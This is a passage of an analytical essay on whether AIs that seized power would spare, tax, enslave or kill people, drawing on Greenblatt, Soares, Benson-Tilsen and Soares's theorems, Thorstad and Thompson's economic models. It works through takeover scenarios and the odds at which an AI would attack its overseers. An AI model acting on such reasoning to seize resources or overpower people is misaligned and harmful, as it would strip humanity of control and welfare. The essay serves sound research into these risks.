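In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that sparing people would probably delay an AI's expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of its eventual resources. He thinks there is perhaps an 85 per cent chance that AIs which seized power would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and about a 20 per cent chance that such a motive would not be enough. If an AI cared so much about speed that a month's delay lost it more than a millionth of what it valued, R would be too high for a slight preference to outweigh. A race between AIs that couldn't agree to slow down would have a similar effect. An AI might also never get round to sparing people, much as organisations neglect small aims that need few resources but are unrelated to their main work.

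An AI with a slight preference for human survival might also save people without saving Earth. Greenblatt imagines an AI that boils the oceans while keeping people in a shelter, or that stores digital copies of their brains, perhaps for a trillionth of its resources. He estimates that if AIs with goals their developers never intended took over, there would be about a 25 per cent chance of human extinction, and about half of the people alive would die. He says his estimates come from low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. A reader who found the structure of his argument reasonable put the chance that AIs would care even a little at 10 to 15 per cent, instead of Greenblatt's 85.

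Soares doubts that an AI with a slight preference about people would prefer them as they are now. In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023) and the discussion below it, he and Christiano consider how people might treat fish. Soares said he might spend $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but if he could, he would rather spend it on getting the fish to develop and learn the meaning of friendship. An AI might likewise spend its trillionth on turning people into something it liked better. Christiano replied that people who are trying to help will usually try something else if they see that the beneficiaries hate the help. Another reader asked why an AI with a trillionth of kindness would not also have a trillionth of enjoyment in exercising power over others. Christiano was arguing only that an AI was unlikely to be indifferent to people. He accepted that its preferences about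 them might conflict with their own, so W might be negative.

This disagreement concerns W much more than R. Yudkowsky says he is answering only the claim that the solar system's size will protect people from AIs that don't care about them. Soares says his post explains only why an indifferent AI would kill people, and he thinks making an AI care slightly would be almost as hard as making it share human values in full. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?*, a forum post from September 2024, describes the exchange as unresolved and asks for a more explicit debate. Calculations about sunlight can't settle the disagreement, because they don't show what an AI would want.

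### Other places to expand and the cost of taking

Another reply is that an AI would mine asteroids instead of bothering people. This would lower R, at least for a while, because an AI with only a few digging machines has to choose where to put each one, and an empty asteroid might be a better site than an inhabited valley. Soares answers that an AI can harvest both. If it is indifferent to people, its decision depends on whether Earth's resources contain more energy than it would take to collect them, which is the rule with V and W set to zero. The factories that would build the first digging machines are also on Earth, so the AI would probably start expanding here.

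The cost of taking, C, can be high even if R is large. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe the economist Robin Hanson's proposal for laws that both people and AIs would have an interest in upholding. Young people could band together and seize the savings of the retired, but they generally don't. If AIs relied on the same property laws when dealing with one another, they would have a reason not to rob people, which would raise C. But Sotala and Yampolskiy answer that the laws would need strong enforcement, which people could not provide alone once AIs had become much more powerful. They say the enforcers would have to include AIs that already shared human values.

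Having several AIs would not necessarily help. A commenter on Soares's post observed that AIs could agree to divide the Sun and the biosphere among themselves and leave people out of the negotiations. A Hoover Institution paper likewise argues that competition between superintelligences is unlikely to protect people. Rivalry would raise C only if at least one AI gained by defending people's property.

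Sparing people might also be risky for the AI. Soares argues that a humanity that had built one superintelligence could build another, and that killing everyone would be easier than guarding against this. The resources needed for guarding count against sparing people, just as R does. Carl Shulman replied that assigning several superintelligent police to each person would take little energy compared with what the person's own body uses. If he is right, guarding people would take very few resources, but only for an AI that already has such police. Christiano thought that for a weaker AI, still fighting for control, killing most people might be the easiest way to win. Greenblatt thinks a very slight wish to keep people alive would be unlikely to prevent many of those deaths.

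## A model of an agent that is indifferent to an inhabited region

In 2015 the physicist Frank Tipler argued that resources are so abundant that powerful AIs would leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a mathematical model to test that claim and Hall and Waser's claims that AIs would find it worthwhile to trade and cooperate. They mostly consider an agent whose W, in the previous section's decision rule, is zero or small, and ask what it would do to a place where people live.

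### Regions, actions and resources

The model divides the universe into regions, each of which is in some state. At each time step, the agent takes one action in every region, and that action and the current state determine the region's next state.

Many actions need resources. At each step the agent allocates some of its resources to the regions, keeps the rest in reserve, and collects what each region yields. Resources can be non-physical, such as knowing how to smelt when the agent can't turn ore into metal without it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares represent space travel by making actions in distant regions useless until the agent has acquired and spent the resources the journey requires.

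The agent gives each region's final state a number and adds the numbers up:

U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here sᵢ is the final state of region i, and Uᵢ(sᵢ) is the value of that state to the agent. The agent chooses the plan with the highest total value across regions. Only the final states count, so how long the plan takes and what happens to anyone along the way don't affect its choice. If the agent is indifferent to region i, Uᵢ is constant.

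The theorems depend on three definitions, which an orchard can illustrate:

- A null action yields no resources beyond those the agent put into it, like walking through the orchard. Picking apples is a non-null action.
- A cheap lunch is a plan for one region in which every action returns at least the resources it used, and at least one action yields something new. Picking apples with a ladder is a cheap lunch, because the agent gets the ladder back.
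- A free lunch is a cheap lunch that needs no resources, like picking the apples within reach.

A cheap lunch is compatible with the agent's plans for other regions if it uses only resources that those plans leave spare. For example, the agent can't use the ladder in the orchard while it needs the ladder to mend a roof.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares give solar panels as an example of a "cheap lunch", since the panels eventually return the energy used to make them. But their formal definition requires each action to return immediately what it used, and making a panel doesn't. Read strictly, the theorems don't cover solar panels, though an agent that maximised its total would still make them if they left it better off in the end.

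### The three theorems

By Theorem 1, if the agent is indifferent to a region that contains a cheap lunch compatible with one of its best plans, then at least one of its best plans includes a non-null action in that region. Adding the cheap lunch to the compatible plan leaves the agent with at least as many resources for everything else, and the agent doesn't care about the change to the region, so the new plan is equally good. A free lunch is compatible with every plan, so if the region contains one, the result holds whatever the agent wants elsewhere. But the agent might equally well choose a best plan that leaves the region alone.

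Theorem 2 gives conditions under which an agent that is indifferent to a region will still act there. Let u be the highest total utility the agent could reach in all the other regions without resources from this one. Suppose a "cheap lunch" in this region would supply the resources for a plan elsewhere that is worth more than u. Then every best plan includes a non-null action in this region, because any plan without one gets at most u from the other regions.

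Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that cares about the region a little. Let Δ be how much more the agent values the region's best state than its worst. If the plan elsewhere is worth more than u + Δ, every best plan again includes a non-null action in the region. Exploiting the region might put it in its worst state, but the agent would lose at most Δ, which is less than it gains. For example, a homeowner who values the view from her kitchen at £500 will block it with a garage if the garage is worth more than £500 to her.

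Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that the proofs aren't difficult, and that the theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds the argument obvious.

### The Bit Universe

A toy world illustrates the theorems. Every region contains the same number of bits, each of which is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. At each step, the agent can burn one bit in each region. Burning a bit permanently turns a 0 or a 1 into an X and gives the agent a unit of energy. The agent can also spend a unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1 or vice versa. It wants as many 1s as possible at the end, though a 1 may be worth more in some regions than in others.

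The model has two regions of three bits each. People live in the first region, which is set to 1 0 1, and they prefer it that way. The second region is uninhabited and set to 0 0 0. The agent gets one point for each 1 in the second region and no points for anything in the first.

If the agent takes no energy from the inhabited region, it can burn one uninhabited bit and use the energy to turn another into a 1. Burning the third would give it energy but leave no bit to use it on, so it finishes with one point. If it burns all three inhabited bits, it can turn all three uninhabited bits into 1s and finish with three points. So u is one, the second plan is worth three, and by Theorem 2 every best plan takes energy from the inhabited region.

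If the uninhabited region had been 1 1 1 from the start, the agent would have had no use for the energy. Theorem 1 would still apply, since burning a bit is a free lunch, but the agent would have had no reason to prefer burning the people's bits to leaving them alone.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove more generally that every best plan in this world burns all the inhabited bits or all but one if the other regions together contain at least as many 0s as there are bits in one region. One bit can survive because the agent may have a spare 0 elsewhere to burn instead.

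An agent that cares about the inhabited region may also interfere with it. For the same example, the table gives the agent's best plan at increasing values of a 1 in the inhabited region. The order of the bits in the uninhabited region doesn't matter.

| Value of a 1 in the inhabited region | Inhabited region at the end | Uninhabited region at the end | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | X X X | 1 1 1 | 3 |
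| ¼ | X X X | 1 1 1 | 3 |
| ¾ | 1 X 1 | 1 1 X | 3½ |
| 2 | 1 1 1 | 1 X X | 7 |

If each 1 in the inhabited region is worth ¼ of a point to the agent, the region can change the agent's score by at most ¾ of a point. The better plan is worth three points, more than 1 + ¾, so Theorem 3 applies. If each 1 is worth ¾, the theorem no longer applies, but the agent still burns the region's 0, which is worth nothing to it. If each 1 is worth 2, the agent takes nothing from the people and spends energy turning their 0 into a 1.

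The pattern 1 0 1 doesn't remain in any row. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that such an agent is unlikely to satisfy people's preferences, whatever it values, because those preferences are complicated and independent of its own. This reason is an assumption about people and AIs that the theorems don't establish. If people happened to prefer 1 1 1, the last row would satisfy them.

### What happens to trade

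None of the theorems distinguishes trading from taking. A non-null action is any action that yields new resources, which includes both buying apples from an orchard's owner and stealing them. Theorem 2 therefore shows that the agent will not ignore a useful region, but it does not rule out that the agent will trade with the people there.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume that the agent picks the best plan available, so they conclude that it will trade and cooperate only as long as this yields more than getting the resources by force or other means. They accept Waser's argument if trade is the easiest way to get resources from people, which they think is a reasonable assumption unless the machine is much more powerful than the whole human race. If the agent could gain far more by rearranging the region, for example by covering it with robotic laboratories that people couldn't stop it from building,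 it would do so with little regard for whether anyone could still live there.

A small change to the Bit Universe produces trade. Suppose the residents turn all their bits to X as soon as the agent tries to burn one, so that it gets nothing. They also offer to give it the energy from two bits if it leaves them the third. The agent accepts because the deal lets it finish with two points instead of one, and the residents keep a third of what they had. If the agent then found a way to burn the bits before the residents could react, it would go back to three points and they would have nothing.

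The model does not specify how much an AI could gain by taking resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think stripping the biosphere would likely be worth the effort. They cite the energy in sunlight and living things, and how readily humans have drawn a surplus from the Earth. The human surplus is good evidence that an agent can gain more resources than it spends, but farmers and miners mostly work land that nobody is defending, so it is weak evidence about the effort needed to take land from people who resist.

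### People as part of the scenery

In the model, people are part of a region's state, and the region responds to each action in a fixed way. A modeller can write resistance into that response, as in the example of the scrambled bits, but the residents can't weigh an offer, form an alliance or bluff. They also can't retaliate directly against the agent's property in another region, because an action in one region changes only that region's state. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model can handle other agents only if the agent has some general way of predicting the results of its actions. In the next section's models, the weaker side makes its own choices.

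The Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced the work in *New paper* (2015), warning that an AI merely indifferent to its operators' goals could have incentives to manipulate, exploit or compete with them. The theorems concern only the resources such an AI would collect, not manipulation.

The agent also knows exactly what each action will do. Its attempts to take something never carry a risk of failure, so any losses that might deter a real AI from trying have to be modelled as certain. This makes taking look safer for the agent than it would be. The separation between regions, on the other hand, understates the danger to inhabitants, because on Earth an agent that took nothing from an inhabited valley could still ruin it by heating the atmosphere from the valley next door.

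The model also simplifies by assuming a perfect optimiser, whereas no actual machine can search through every possible plan. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say their model can't show when a limited agent would start to behave like the perfect one. They still think a sufficiently powerful limited agent would very probably strip a region of its resources if it could work out how.

Neyer (2022), in *Questions about "formalizing instrumental goals"*, argues that such simplifications together hide an AI's dependence on people. An AI's processors fail, and to replace them it needs data-centre staff, chip manufacturers and international trade, none of which it fully understands. If it mistook part of that chain for spare resources, it could destroy itself. Neyer concludes that supporting the people around it may be its safest course. He had worked on data-centre reliability at Google, where it proved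 very hard to get a robot to reseat an optical cable.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention that a modeller could represent the agent's death by having it lose all its useful actions if certain regions entered certain states. An agent with perfect knowledge would then spare only the people it needed. Neyer's agent is safer to live with because it doesn't know which people it needs.

In the comments, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo replied that this was a good argument against killing people suddenly, but not against gradually automating their work. He wrote that people are cheap workers now but won't be indefinitely, and that automation would also reduce their power over decisions about the future. He added that many rulers have got cheap labour by enslaving people. Another commenter, Donald Hobson, imagined an AI that quietly built self-replicating robots in a remote place. The robots could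 take ten times as long as people to do each job, provided they were reliable.

Neyer welcomed Ngo's distinction and turned to what gradual replacement would look like. He suggested watching for a sealed data centre that repaired itself using discarded electronics, which he said was far off in 2022. Under the earlier rule, the AI's need for maintenance raises V, the value of what people provide, but only until machines can do the maintenance.

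### Thorstad's criticism

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, accepts the theorems but argues that they do little to support fears of catastrophe. He thinks those fears require showing that many kinds of intelligent agent would probably pursue goals such as power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, not just that power would be useful to them. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

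Thorstad finds the first two theorems plausible but unsurprising, since he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them every morning. This is fair, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares said much the same about their proofs. The theorems still answer Tipler, who thought that abundance elsewhere would make a powerful AI leave people alone. They don't bear on whether anyone will build an AI that is indifferent to people.

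Thorstad objects to Theorem 3 for a different reason. An agent that cares about several regions will sometimes move resources from one to another, as a government does when it taxes a city to pay for a rural hospital. The theorem would support fears of catastrophe only if such transfers were likely to be large enough to disempower humanity, and he finds no argument for that in the paper.

He also objects that nothing in the paper suggests that the inhabited region would have a low weight. Human designers presumably set the weights, and he thinks they could easily set that one high. The last row of the table suggests that this would solve only half the problem. A high weight stops the agent from stripping the region, but the agent still replaces 1 0 1 with 1 1 1. The designers would also need to make it value what the residents value, which is harder than raising a weight. Thorstad is right,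 though, that the theorems give no reason to think the designers would fail.

His "wise fool" objection is that the agent is clever enough to overpower humanity but has a goal as crude as counting 1s. A more sophisticated agent might refuse to do certain things whatever the benefit, or give priority to the worst-off. If it did neither, he suggests, designers could cap its utility or make it averse to risk. Neither measure would help by itself in the Bit Universe, where the number of bits already limits the agent's utility and nothing is risky. In the real world, risk aversion could help if taking resources were riskier than trading for them.

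In another, more promising proposal of his, the agent would estimate how likely people are to judge an action morally non-catastrophic, and ignore any action that scored too low. The estimates would have to be good, and the designers would have to make sure the agent acted on them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares had recommended either choosing better goals or limiting how hard the agent optimises. They warned that an agent seeking only a good-enough result might still get it by building a powerful maximiser, and in 2016 they thought nobody yet knew how to avoid such problems reliably.

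In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) agrees that Benson-Tilsen and Soares rely on specific assumptions about regions and how resources grow, but he finds some truth in their conclusion using a more general definition of power. He thinks this truth may be of limited use for predicting how agents behave, except those with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. He doesn't defend the whole argument for catastrophe.

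*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) leaves the regional model to a longer version of the paper and focuses on later theorems about which actions most possible goals would favour. Thorstad argues that one can infer little about a particular agent from counting goals this way. There are many ways to harm an old lady crossing the road and few ways to help her, he notes, but this doesn't make him likely to harm her. His objection doesn't affect Theorem 2, which assumes that a single agent is indifferent, but it does affect Benson-Tilsen and Soares's remark that "most agents" will have a strong incentive to gather resources, since they neither count agents nor explain how anyone would train them.

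Thorstad also doubts that systems trained on vast amounts of human writing would have such crude goals. Soares once imagined an AI that kidnapped people to experiment on after being told to cure cancer. Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. It answered that it would not, because its goal would be to save lives and end suffering. This is evidence that the model could recognise the moral objection, but much weaker evidence about how a system would behave if it could act on such a plan and gain by it.

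## Models in which the stronger side can trade, tax or steal

The people in Thompson's models, unlike the inhabitants of Benson-Tilsen and Soares's regions, can act for themselves. Depending on the case, they can punish the AI, leave its territory or produce less, and the AI has to take this into account. The AI is indifferent to people and wants something like paperclips, which require zinc. People own the zinc, so the AI can either buy it at the market price or steal it.

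Tyler Cowen, an economist who had promised to share any serious model of AI catastrophe, recommended the paper in the Marginal Revolution post *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025). He welcomed it as a contribution to a literature, but not as the final word. Other published responses are hard to find.

### When people can punish theft

The AI does best if it steals the zinc and nobody reacts, since it then gets the zinc without paying. It does worse if it buys the zinc, and worst if it steals the zinc and people take it back and punish the AI, for example by fining it, limiting its electricity or cutting off its internet access. An AI that expects punishment will therefore buy.

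Whether the AI should expect punishment depends on whether a theft would cost people more than punishing it. If a theft would cost them 50 and a sanction 30, they will impose the sanction, so the AI buys and both sides gain. If the theft would cost them only 20, they do better to let it go, so the AI steals. Thompson compares this to the crime that societies tolerate because eliminating it would be too expensive. But his game covers only one encounter. People who expected a hundred thefts of 20 would have good reason to spend 30 punishing the first to deter the rest, just as shops prosecute shoplifters over goods worth less than the court case.

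People do as well in this case as in any that Thompson considers, but only because they can punish the AI for stealing. Without that threat, the AI would steal however much it gained from trade. In the earlier rule, sanctions raise C, the cost of taking. Thompson thinks sanctions could restrain a moderately powerful AI, but not one far stronger than any government, because it could evade or undo them.

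### When people can move to a rival

Suppose that no government can punish the AI, but other AIs of equal strength control territories nearby. Thompson borrows his reasoning here from the economist Charles Tiebout, who argued in 1956 that residents choose among towns by moving to the one whose taxes and services suit them. The AI can now skim, taking some of the zinc but leaving enough that people stay. If it ever takes everything, people move part of their mining to a rival's territory and never bring it back.

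The AI must choose between taking a lot once and little in later years, or taking a moderate amount every year. If it is patient enough, it takes the moderate amount, and people stay. The exact condition is the same as in the next case.

The threat to leave works only if there is somewhere better to go. Thompson assumes there is, perhaps because the rival AI wants less zinc or is more benevolent. If the neighbouring AI would take just as much, people would have no reason to move, and the local AI would have no reason to hold back. The assumption isn't far-fetched, since a patient neighbour that hoped to keep the new arrivals might also take only a small share, but the AIs would also gain by agreeing not to compete. They might instead fight, and *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?* warns that intense conflicts among superintelligences could make the Earth uninhabitable, leaving people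 nowhere to go.

### A single ruler with a lasting stake in what people make

People have nowhere else to go if the AIs collude or if one of them overpowers the rest. Thompson's argument that people would probably survive even then comes from the economist Mancur Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). Olson had read about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed his territory heavily but also suppressed its roving bandits. Most people there seem to have preferred him to the bandits, and Olson wanted to know why, since Feng was in effect a thief who stayed.

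Olson argued that a roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind, since he will soon be gone. People who expect to be robbed produce little, so there is little to steal. A bandit who can keep the others out does better by taking a share each year, because people who can keep the rest will work and invest. McGuire and Olson (1998), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, add that he benefits from making clear in advance how large the share will be. Olson called this an encompassing interest: the ruler has so large a stake in the territory that he loses when it does. He compared such a ruler to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, rather than to a wolf.

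The ruler still raises taxes until a further rise would shrink output so much that he would collect less. He also neglects projects that would benefit his subjects more than him. A ruler who takes a third of everything will pay for a road only if it adds at least three times its cost to his subjects' income. A road that costs $1 million and adds $2 million would bring him only about $670,000, so he won't build it.

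Thompson puts an AI in the ruler's place. People have no moves in this version. After losing everything, they simply make less zinc, either because they see no point or because the theft destroyed their equipment. Let S be what the AI gets in the year it takes everything, s what it gets in each later year from the people it has impoverished, and T what it gets each year by taxing them. The discount factor δ is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much next year's zinc counts today. An AI that always taxes gets a total worth

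T + δT + δ²T + … = T/(1 − δ)

and one that steals gets

S + δs + δ²s + … = S + δs/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both totals by 1 − δ shows that taxing is at least as good when T ≥ S − δS + δs, which rearranges to

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

The right-hand side is the AI's immediate gain from stealing instead of taxing. The left-hand side is the later fall in its takings, discounted by a year.

Suppose that S is 10, T is 4 and s is 1. Then taxing is at least as good for the AI as stealing if δ is at least 6/9, or about 0.67. An AI with a δ of 0.9 gets 40 by taxing and 19 by stealing, so it taxes. An AI with a δ of 0.5 gets 8 by taxing and 11 by stealing, so it steals.

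A δ of 0.67 corresponds to an interest rate of 50 per cent a year, and most human investors are more patient than that. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be even more patient, because it can make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan.

However, an AI that could live for ever might still expect a rival or a newer AI to displace it. Olson pointed out that a ruler gains by confiscating any asset that is worth more now than the taxes it would yield during his reign. If the AI put its chance of being displaced at 40 per cent a year, it would value next year's zinc at only 0.6 of this year's, even if it cared about the distant future as much as the present, and so it would steal.

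Fast growth has a similar effect. If an AI could use zinc to build factories that doubled its resources every year, a tonne next year would be worth half a tonne now. It would then have reason to seize the zinc at once, because it wanted as many paperclips as possible in the long run.

The threshold also depends on how efficiently the AI can tax, because the more it can take each year, the less patient it has to be to keep people alive. If it could take 9 a year without discouraging anyone from working, δ would only need to be 0.11, so even a very impatient AI would keep people alive, though they would be much poorer than if it took 4. Olson thought that Stalin's method of taxing let communist regimes take a larger share of output than any others had, and a superintelligence might well find a better method.

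A ruler may also want something other than revenue. In Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), Cowen doubted that settled bandits are much better than roving ones, since the argument depends on their maximising profit, and Stalin and Mao did not. An AI with a fixed goal might fit Olson's description more closely than Stalin did. But if its goal were to maximise paperclips, it would look after people only as long as they were a good source of materials such as zinc.

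Thompson suggests that an AI might go further and commit to a fixed tax schedule or a cap on its share, so that people felt safe enough to produce more. Human rulers have sometimes done this. Olson was more pessimistic, arguing that nobody can fully trust an absolute ruler's promises because no judge can overrule him. If people doubted the AI's promise, they would not produce much more, and the AI would gain little by making it.

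### Why the AI never trades in these cases

The skimming AI and the taxing AI both take part of what people make and give nothing in return. People survive, but they would be better off if the AI had never arrived, except that Olson's ruler might protect them from other thieves.

This result follows directly from how Thompson ranks the AI's payoffs. Let E be what it gets from a year of trade. In both cases he assumes that

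S > T > s > E

Since T is greater than E every year, no amount of patience could make the AI prefer trade. He even ranks trade below stealing from people who have already lost everything. In his one-time game, described below, he instead ranks trade above stealing from people who have little. His reason is that stealing so little zinc would waste energy and computing power the AI could use elsewhere, but that would seem to apply to an impoverished population in any year.

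Whether taxing beats trading depends on how many resources the AI uses to make the goods it trades. Armstrong's AI bought a cat video with two hamburgers that it could make using 5 joules each. Suppose people make 6 tonnes of zinc a year when the AI takes half, so it collects 3. If it instead offered them food and machines for their zinc, they might make 10 tonnes and sell it 8. If the food and machines used up resources worth only 1 tonne of zinc, the AI would end up with 7 tonnes, so it would prefer trading to taxing, and people would gain too.

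People might not gain much from trading with the AI. Thompson's E assumes that the AI pays the market price, but a sole buyer could pay less. The AI could also tax people and then buy some of what remained. But the example shows that an AI strong enough to tax people can still prefer to buy from them, if paying them costs it little and makes them work harder.

### Payment in advance

In the last case, an AI far stronger than people meets them only once, perhaps because many AIs have a weak claim to the same zinc. Unlike a settled ruler, this AI has no reason to leave people something for next year. Thompson's solution comes from *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson 2007), a study of nineteenth-century African villages that traded with stronger caravans.

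People move first. They can pile up zinc for sale or make only what they need for themselves. If they pile it up, the AI steals it. If they make only what they need, the AI can steal that small amount, ignore them, or pay now for zinc that they promise to make later. Thompson ranks its payoffs as

S > E > I > s

where I is what it gets by ignoring people and using its time elsewhere. Stealing from people who have almost nothing is now the worst choice. The AI pays in advance if it can wait for delivery, which means that βE ≥ I, where β is its discount factor for the wait. If E is 4 and I is 3, β must be at least 0.75. Otherwise, it ignores people and they live at subsistence.

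Thompson's payoffs don't support his claim that people do worse in each successive case. If the passing AI pays in advance, people get their highest payoff, the same as when a government protects them, whereas under the taxing ruler they lose something every year. They do better against the passing AI because Thompson lets them hold back their output to get paid, a choice he doesn't give them under the ruler.

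His reason for expecting people to keep their promise is also weak. He says that if they took the payment and made nothing, the AI would seize the little they had. But he has already assumed that stealing so little isn't worth the AI's while. If so, it still wouldn't be after a broken promise, and people could keep the payment and skip the work. An AI that foresaw this would not pay. Leeson's caravans would face this problem less, because by the time a caravan found that a village had nothing to deliver, it had already made the journey and might as well take what was there.

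An AI could make people deliver by threatening something worse than the loss of their goods. But then it could also threaten people who refused to work, and they could no longer withhold anything. Payment in advance therefore works only if the AI is strong enough to rob people and collect its debts, but for some reason cannot force them to work.

Leeson identified two further limits. The first is that credit protects only goods that do not exist yet. It worked for rubber, ivory and beeswax, which villagers could leave uncollected until a buyer had paid, but it worked poorly for livestock and for people whom traders wanted as slaves. Farmland, ore deposits and sunlight also exist already, so credit would not protect people from an AI that wanted those resources. The second is that a caravan with no competitors could pay villagers barely more than they would get by making only what they needed,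 leaving them close to subsistence. The people in Thompson's model get their best payoff only if something keeps the price up.

### When the AI can use the land itself

All the cases except the first depend on people being able to withhold something, either by leaving or by producing less. Thompson's point about the opportunity cost of the AI's computing time shows that people's zinc would be worth having, but not that it would be worth more than what the AI could produce on the same land without them.

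Suppose, then, that the AI can clear people off the land and earn R a year by using it. This is the R of the earlier rule, counted year by year. Clearing the land gives the AI everything people have in the first year and R in every later year, for a total of S + δR/(1 − δ). R takes the place of s in the condition, and taxing is at least as good as clearing when

δ(S − R) ≥ S − T

With S at 10 and T at 4 as before, the AI needs the following patience to prefer taxing:

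| What the AI earns each year without people (R) | Smallest δ at which it taxes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.86 |
| 3.5 | 0.92 |
| 4 or more | none |

If R is greater than T, the AI gets more from clearing the land in every year, including the first, so it wouldn't spare anyone however patient it was. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome happens only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is short-sighted. But when R exceeds T, that outcome can happen even if the AI is patient. Moving away wouldn't help either if the rival could use its land just as well without people.

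Patience can even make an AI more dangerous. Suppose R is 5 and clearing the land has a one-time cost of 12, because people resist or the AI must convert the land to its own use. An AI with a δ of 0.8 gets 20 by taxing and 18 by clearing, so it taxes. One with a δ of 0.9 gets 40 by taxing and 43 by clearing, so it clears.

The AI could remove people from places where using the land itself would yield more than taxing them, and tax people everywhere else. If its methods improved faster than theirs, R would overtake T in one place after another, and an AI that had taxed people for decades would start to remove them, even though its goals and patience had not changed.

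A province with nobody to farm it paid no taxes, so Olson's rulers had little use for land without people, and R was close to zero. That is probably the most important difference between them and a superintelligence. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if people could produce more of value to a superintelligence from a given amount of sunlight than it could produce on its own. If he is right, R is greater than T, and Olson's argument gives people no protection. Until the AI has machines that can do what people do, T could be well above R, and the argument would apply.

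### Enslavement and bribes

Thompson considers the objection that an AI might enslave people, and answers that the AI would have the same incentives as the ruler. A slave-owner who owns someone's output for life has a reason to keep that person productive. A patient AI would therefore provide food, healthcare and education if they raised the total it could extract, and it would avoid torture if torture lowered it. He calls this protection against gratuitous cruelty, but it wouldn't protect people from cruelty that made them work harder. An enslaved person might also be healthy and well educated and still have almost no options.

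The same reasoning also gives a stronger agent no reason to protect people who produce nothing. Thompson treats humanity as a single player with a single payoff, but an AI could distinguish between a miner and someone too ill to work. Olson says that a settled bandit will forbid the murder of his subjects because each of them is a source of taxes, but this gives him no reason to protect anyone who pays no taxes. Olson also explained why hunter-gatherers had little reason to keep slaves: captives could not produce enough beyond their own food to make guarding them worthwhile. An AI might make the same calculation about many people whom a human society would support.

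Thompson's remaining suggestion concerns an AI that needs nothing from people and so has little reason to steal, but harms them as a side effect. *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?* describes how this could happen if the clean air, water and stable climate that people need interfered with the AI's operations. Thompson proposes that people could pay the AI to do less damage. He takes the idea from the economist Ronald Coase, who pointed out in 1960 that the victim of a nuisance can pay for it to stop. If soot from a factory ruins a laundry's sheets, and a filter would cost the factory less than the ruined sheets cost the laundry, the laundry can pay the factory to fit the filter at a price that benefits both.

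He adds that the worse the damage, the more reason people have to find a way to pay, provided that it isn't too expensive to agree on the terms and enforce them. But they may lack the means to pay. An AI that needs nothing from people has little use for what they make, and it could take anything they owned that it did want. They might offer future work, as the villagers did, but only an AI that valued the work would accept. And since the AI could start polluting again as soon as the payments stopped, people would have to keep producing something it wanted for as long as its factories ran.

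## Models in which fighting is risky and agreements can be enforced

Thompson's AI always knows how people will respond if it steals. A real AI would have to consider that an attempt to overpower people might fail, and that people might then shut it down for good. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that this risk matters most for AIs that might defeat humanity but could not be confident of doing so. Such an AI has less motive to attack than an overwhelmingly powerful one, because it is more likely to fail and lose what it could have gained by cooperating.

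### The break-even chance of success

Armstrong's threshold of 1 in 1,000 for his video-buying AI is one case of a general rule. If an AI has a chance p of winning, attacking gives it on average

p × win + (1 − p) × lose

where "win" and "lose" are how much it values each result. It does better by attacking than by cooperating only if

p > (cooperate − lose) / (win − lose)

Suppose an AI wants as many paperclips as possible and values each extra tonne of steel as much as the last. If it would get 1 per cent of the world's resources by cooperating, and either everything or nothing by attacking, it attacks when its chance of winning is above 1 per cent.

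An AI with modest aims might receive the same 1 per cent of the world's resources but get 90 per cent of its possible satisfaction from them. It could gain only the remaining 10 per cent by attacking and would risk the 90 per cent it already has, so it attacks only if its chance of winning is above 90 per cent. Many AIs might fall in between. If an AI's satisfaction rose with the square root of its resources, 1 per cent of the resources would give it 10 per cent of its possible satisfaction, and it would attack only if its chance of winning were above 10 per cent.

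Yudkowsky argued that an AI would want the Sun's whole output if even one of its goals always benefited a little from more energy. Such a goal is enough to make the AI take the energy when it gives up nothing and risks nothing by doing so. When taking the energy is risky, the small gain has to outweigh everything the AI might lose. But the second AI would still attack if it were 95 per cent sure of winning, so modest aims protect people only from an AI that has real doubts about winning.

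People can raise the threshold by offering the AI more for cooperating or by making victory less valuable to it. Shulman suggests that if nobody can make robustly safe AIs, people might still reduce the danger by building AIs whose demands would take little to satisfy. He also suggests that people could credibly commit to narrowing the gap between what an AI gets by cooperating and what it would get from a successful attack.

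The threshold can also fall to zero. If an AI expects people to shut it down whatever it does, cooperating is worth no more to it than losing, so it does better by attacking, however small its chance of winning.

### Why rational enemies usually settle

The two sides can bargain over the value of cooperating, which the formula treats as fixed. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, imagine people and AIs competing for a stock of resources. A war would destroy a fifth of the stock, and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. So each expects 40 per cent of the stock from a war, and both would prefer any division that gave each more than that.

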